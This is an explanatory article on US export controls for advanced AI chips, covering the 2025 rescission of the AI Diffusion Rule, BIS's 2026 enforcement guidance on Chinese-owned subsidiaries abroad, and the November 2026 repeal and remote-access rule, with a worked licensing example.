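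Accurate descriptions of the May step are also easy to find. Reed Smith wrote that BIS had "announced its intent to rescind" the rule, and The Washington Times (2025) reported on 14 May that Trump's team was beginning "the process of canceling it". In July 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper mainly about British AI regulation, cited the controls on chips for China as an example of a Biden-era policy that could survive Trump's push to undo Biden's work. A year later, *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026) stated that Commerce had "announced that it would rescind" the rule, which was the position at the time.

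### Why the two acts are easy to confuse

No source documents how anyone came to confuse the two acts, so the following explanations are inferences.

The most likely reason for the confusion is that the same words describe both acts. "Biden's AI rules" can refer to the executive order, the chip regulation or both, and the Commerce spokeswoman called the regulation "the Biden AI rule". Trump revoked the AI order in a document titled *Initial Rescissions*, and Commerce later announced a "rescission" of the chip rule. Nvidia described the rule as "revoked" before Commerce made its announcement.

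The two acts are probably also easy to confuse because the same president opposed both measures and acted against both within four months. Engadget's report covers the May announcement and then, in a separate sentence, mentions that Trump had earlier "walked back the broader AI guidelines" of October 2023. If an editor shortened this to "Trump revoked Biden's AI rules", the summary would be roughly true of the two acts together, but readers couldn't tell which one ended the chip rule.

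Timing may have contributed to the confusion. The Biden administration announced the chip rule only a week before Trump revoked the order, so a reader could easily assume the rule was among the last-minute Biden measures that Trump canceled on his first day.

The two documents also shared a computing threshold for AI models, as Jenner & Block points out. This might mislead a specialist who remembered the figure of 10^26 operations but not which document it came from. It is probably the weakest of these explanations for general readers' confusion, since few of them would know the figure.

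## The chip controls that remained, and the formal repeal of November 2026

The older limits on selling advanced chips to China outlasted both the revocation of Biden's AI order and Commerce's announcement in May 2025 that it was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule. Some of the best evidence is BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule published on 15 January that loosened those limits. BIS had previously presumed that it should refuse applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. Under the new rule, it would judge these applications case by case if the exporter met certain conditions. The change made sense only if exporters still needed a license almost a year after Trump revoked the AI order.

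The new policy covers chips rated below 21,000 TPP, a limit about a third above the H100's rating, with total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Applicants must certify that the sales will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips leave. The applicant must also list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

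Only exports from the United States qualify, although most of these chips are made in Asia. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* connects this condition to a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States. In December 2025, Trump announced that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 if the U.S. government received 25% of the revenue. The law firm reads the tariff and the BIS rule as together carrying out that plan.

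BIS kept the presumption of denial for more powerful chips, for shipments to China from third countries, and for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A dispute over those companies' position arose a few months later.

### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries abroad

The dispute was about the headquarters requirement of November 2023, which covers sales of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS moved the part covering the more powerful chips (3A090.a) and computers containing them from section 744.23 to section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), and merged it into the new worldwide license requirement. The headquarters test probably seemed redundant there, since sales to almost every foreign buyer would need a license or an exception anyway.

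The move caused confusion in May 2025, when BIS told its staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. For the more powerful chips, the general requirement that covered a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia was now in a paragraph from that rule. Companies could not tell whether BIS had stopped enforcing the whole paragraph or only the parts that were new in 2025. The less powerful chips (3A090.b) did not have this problem because their headquarters requirement had stayed in section 744.23.

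Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the resulting "uncertainty in the trade community". On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the agency was still enforcing the headquarters requirement for the more powerful chips. BIS reasoned that because the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, the non-enforcement policy had only ever applied to sales to other buyers. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing the chips.

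BIS maintained that nothing had lapsed in the meantime. A spokesperson quoted by Quartz (2026) said the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023". Critics such as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the non-enforcement policy had let Chinese subsidiaries abroad buy advanced chips without a license.

The January 2026 rule on the H200 supports BIS's position. It kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, which the agency probably would not have done if it thought they no longer needed licenses. The critics could reply that this showed only that the requirement was still in the regulations, which they could accept because their complaint was about enforcement.

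The wording of the 2025 announcement supports them on that point. BIS announced that officials were not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO, writing less than three weeks before the 2026 guidance came out, called this a "blanket non-enforcement policy toward the rule". In the guidance, BIS described its announcement more narrowly, saying it had promised not to enforce the rule's "new compliance requirements".

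BIS probably has the better legal argument, because deciding not to enforce a regulation does not repeal it. The EAR still required a license for these sales throughout the year. But an exporter who read the announcement in May 2025 could reasonably have concluded that BIS would not punish a sale to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia. So the two sides are partly answering different questions, one about what the law required and the other about what companies could do without being penalized.

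Figures for how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought this way are allegations unless sales or shipping records support them. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) said only that a gap "may have" let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation more powerful than the H200. It also put the gap at 18 months, but just over twelve months passed between the May 2025 announcement and the guidance.

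BIS seemed to think some unlicensed chips had reached data centers. In the guidance, it told "bona fide operators" that they did not have to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice", and it directed companies to the procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations. Holland & Knight points out that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. These passages do not establish that any particular sale took place.

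The requirement that BIS confirmed is stricter than the original in one respect. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that under section 744.23, an exporter needed a license only if it had "knowledge" that the buyer had a Chinese parent. Section 742.6 has no such condition, so an exporter who sold H100s to a company in Malaysia without knowing that its ultimate parent was in Shenzhen could now face a penalty. BIS presented the requirement as a continuation of the 2023 rule, but it was enforcing a version that the AI Diffusion Rule had changed.

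### The delay before the formal repeal

BIS had tried to repeal part of the AI Diffusion Rule earlier in 2026. It sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House budget office for review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had said in the government's published agenda that this rule would rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule, and that the agency intended to issue a simpler framework for deploying American AI abroad.

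Commerce acknowledged to GAO in January 2026 that the AI Diffusion Rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department finished the rulemaking to repeal it. GAO was considering whether the May 2025 press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, which can then vote them down. Commerce argued that the release was only a first step. GAO agreed about the planned rescission, but found that the non-enforcement policy was a final decision with real effects on companies, and therefore a rule that Commerce had to submit.

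### What BIS removed and kept on 19 November 2026

The formal repeal came in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect when BIS published it on 19 November (91 FR 74970). As its title suggests, the 2026 rule was mainly about remote access to chips. BIS wrote that it "formally rescinds the regulations implementing the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule", and that BIS had announced the rescission in May 2025. BIS did not attribute the rescission to Trump's revocation of the AI order.

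BIS also said that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". This is true of the new worldwide requirement, which BIS abandoned two days before companies had to comply. It is less accurate for section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) as a whole, because BIS had confirmed in May that it was enforcing the headquarters requirement through that paragraph.

BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS still published the rule and amended the EAR.

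Gayed's article for investors, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), lists the deletions. BIS removed the worldwide license requirement, the country caps on computing power, the exceptions for favored countries and small orders, and the system of validated data centers. It also removed the controls on model weights, including classification 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule that extended them to weights produced abroad.

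Morrison Foerster describes this as the removal of "most" of the AI Diffusion Rule, because BIS kept two parts. One is License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which is for the supply chain. The other is the worldwide reach of section 734.9(h), which brings certain foreign-made advanced chips under the EAR. Without that reach, a chip made in Taiwan and shipped directly to Malaysia might have escaped the license requirements that BIS was about to add.

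BIS also restored the license requirements that had applied to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 before the AI Diffusion Rule. It had to write these back into section 742.6 because the worldwide requirement had absorbed them.

### What BIS added

The first new control concerns Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries. BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could generally rent them from a data center in another country.

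BIS closed much of this gap by controlling the chips that go into the data center. Under the new section 744.24, an exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to provide significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s. BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centers, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among them.

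The control can also apply after the chips have arrived. If a data center in Thailand buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company, it needs a license for the change of use. BIS will review applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, because it did not consider them the same security threat.

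Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such companies before 19 November had until 17 February 2027 (90 days) to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable" and advised companies to consider raising their concerns during the comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027.

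The second new control is a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a higher than normal risk that buyers would divert chips elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need a license if the exporter files the required reports. BIS also warned that countries which tolerated evasion could face import restrictions or further license requirements.

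Like the AI Diffusion Rule, this requirement applies to ordinary buyers in countries that are not under an arms embargo. But it covers five countries, while the earlier rule covered nearly the whole world, and it has no national caps.

### Later changes to the due diligence rule

BIS kept the due diligence rule of January 2025 but changed it twice in 2026. Under the rule, BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

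Chip designers with "authorized" status, which helps their manufacturers overcome the presumption, originally had to apply for approval by 13 April 2026 to keep that status. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. Designers who apply by then may count as authorized for another 180 days.

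In the November rule, BIS made the presumption harder to overcome. If a chip's designer is in a place where advanced chips can't be sent without a license, manufacturers now have fewer ways to show that the chip is not a controlled AI chip. Morrison Foerster notes that the location of the designer's ultimate parent company can matter too.

### One sale, three buyers and four dates

To see how the controls changed for different buyers, suppose an American exporter wants to sell 5,000 Nvidia H100s for ordinary commercial use to a firm in China, to that firm's subsidiary in Malaysia, or to a Malaysian-owned firm in Malaysia. The order is too large for the AI Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception, none of the buyers is a validated end user, and the Malaysian-owned firm does not rent computing power to Chinese companies.

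| Buyer | 21 January 2025 | 16 May 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm in China | License needed | License needed | License needed | License needed |
| Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia | License needed, on the likelier reading | **Disputed:** needed according to BIS, not needed in practice according to critics | License needed | License needed |
| Malaysian-owned firm in Malaysia | No license needed | Needed on paper, but BIS did not enforce the requirement | Needed on paper, but BIS did not enforce the requirement | License needed |

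The exporter needed a license for the firm in China on all four dates. Its chances of getting one improved in January 2026 because the H100 is below the performance limits for case-by-case review.

It is slightly uncertain whether the headquarters requirement applied to the subsidiary on 21 January 2025. BIS had already moved that requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule's new paragraph, and companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May. Someone could argue that the delay suspended the old requirement too. More likely, BIS was giving companies time to prepare for new obligations and expected them to keep meeting existing ones, and it later described the 2023 requirement in the same way. By 1 June 2026, BIS had published its guidance, and exporters could no longer assume that it would overlook a sale to the subsidiary. From 19 November, the subsidiary's location in Malaysia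 was also enough to make such a sale require a license, because the subsidiary had no American parent that could exempt it.

The Malaysian-owned firm could buy the chips freely on the day after Trump revoked the AI order because the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance date was still months away. On 16 May 2025, the day after that date, the rule's worldwide license requirement applied to the sale, but BIS had told its staff not to enforce it. The formal repeal in November 2026 made the firm's position worse because BIS replaced that requirement with one it intended to enforce. If the chips had already been on their way when the new rule took effect, the exporter might have been able to deliver them without a license under a 30-day transition clause.
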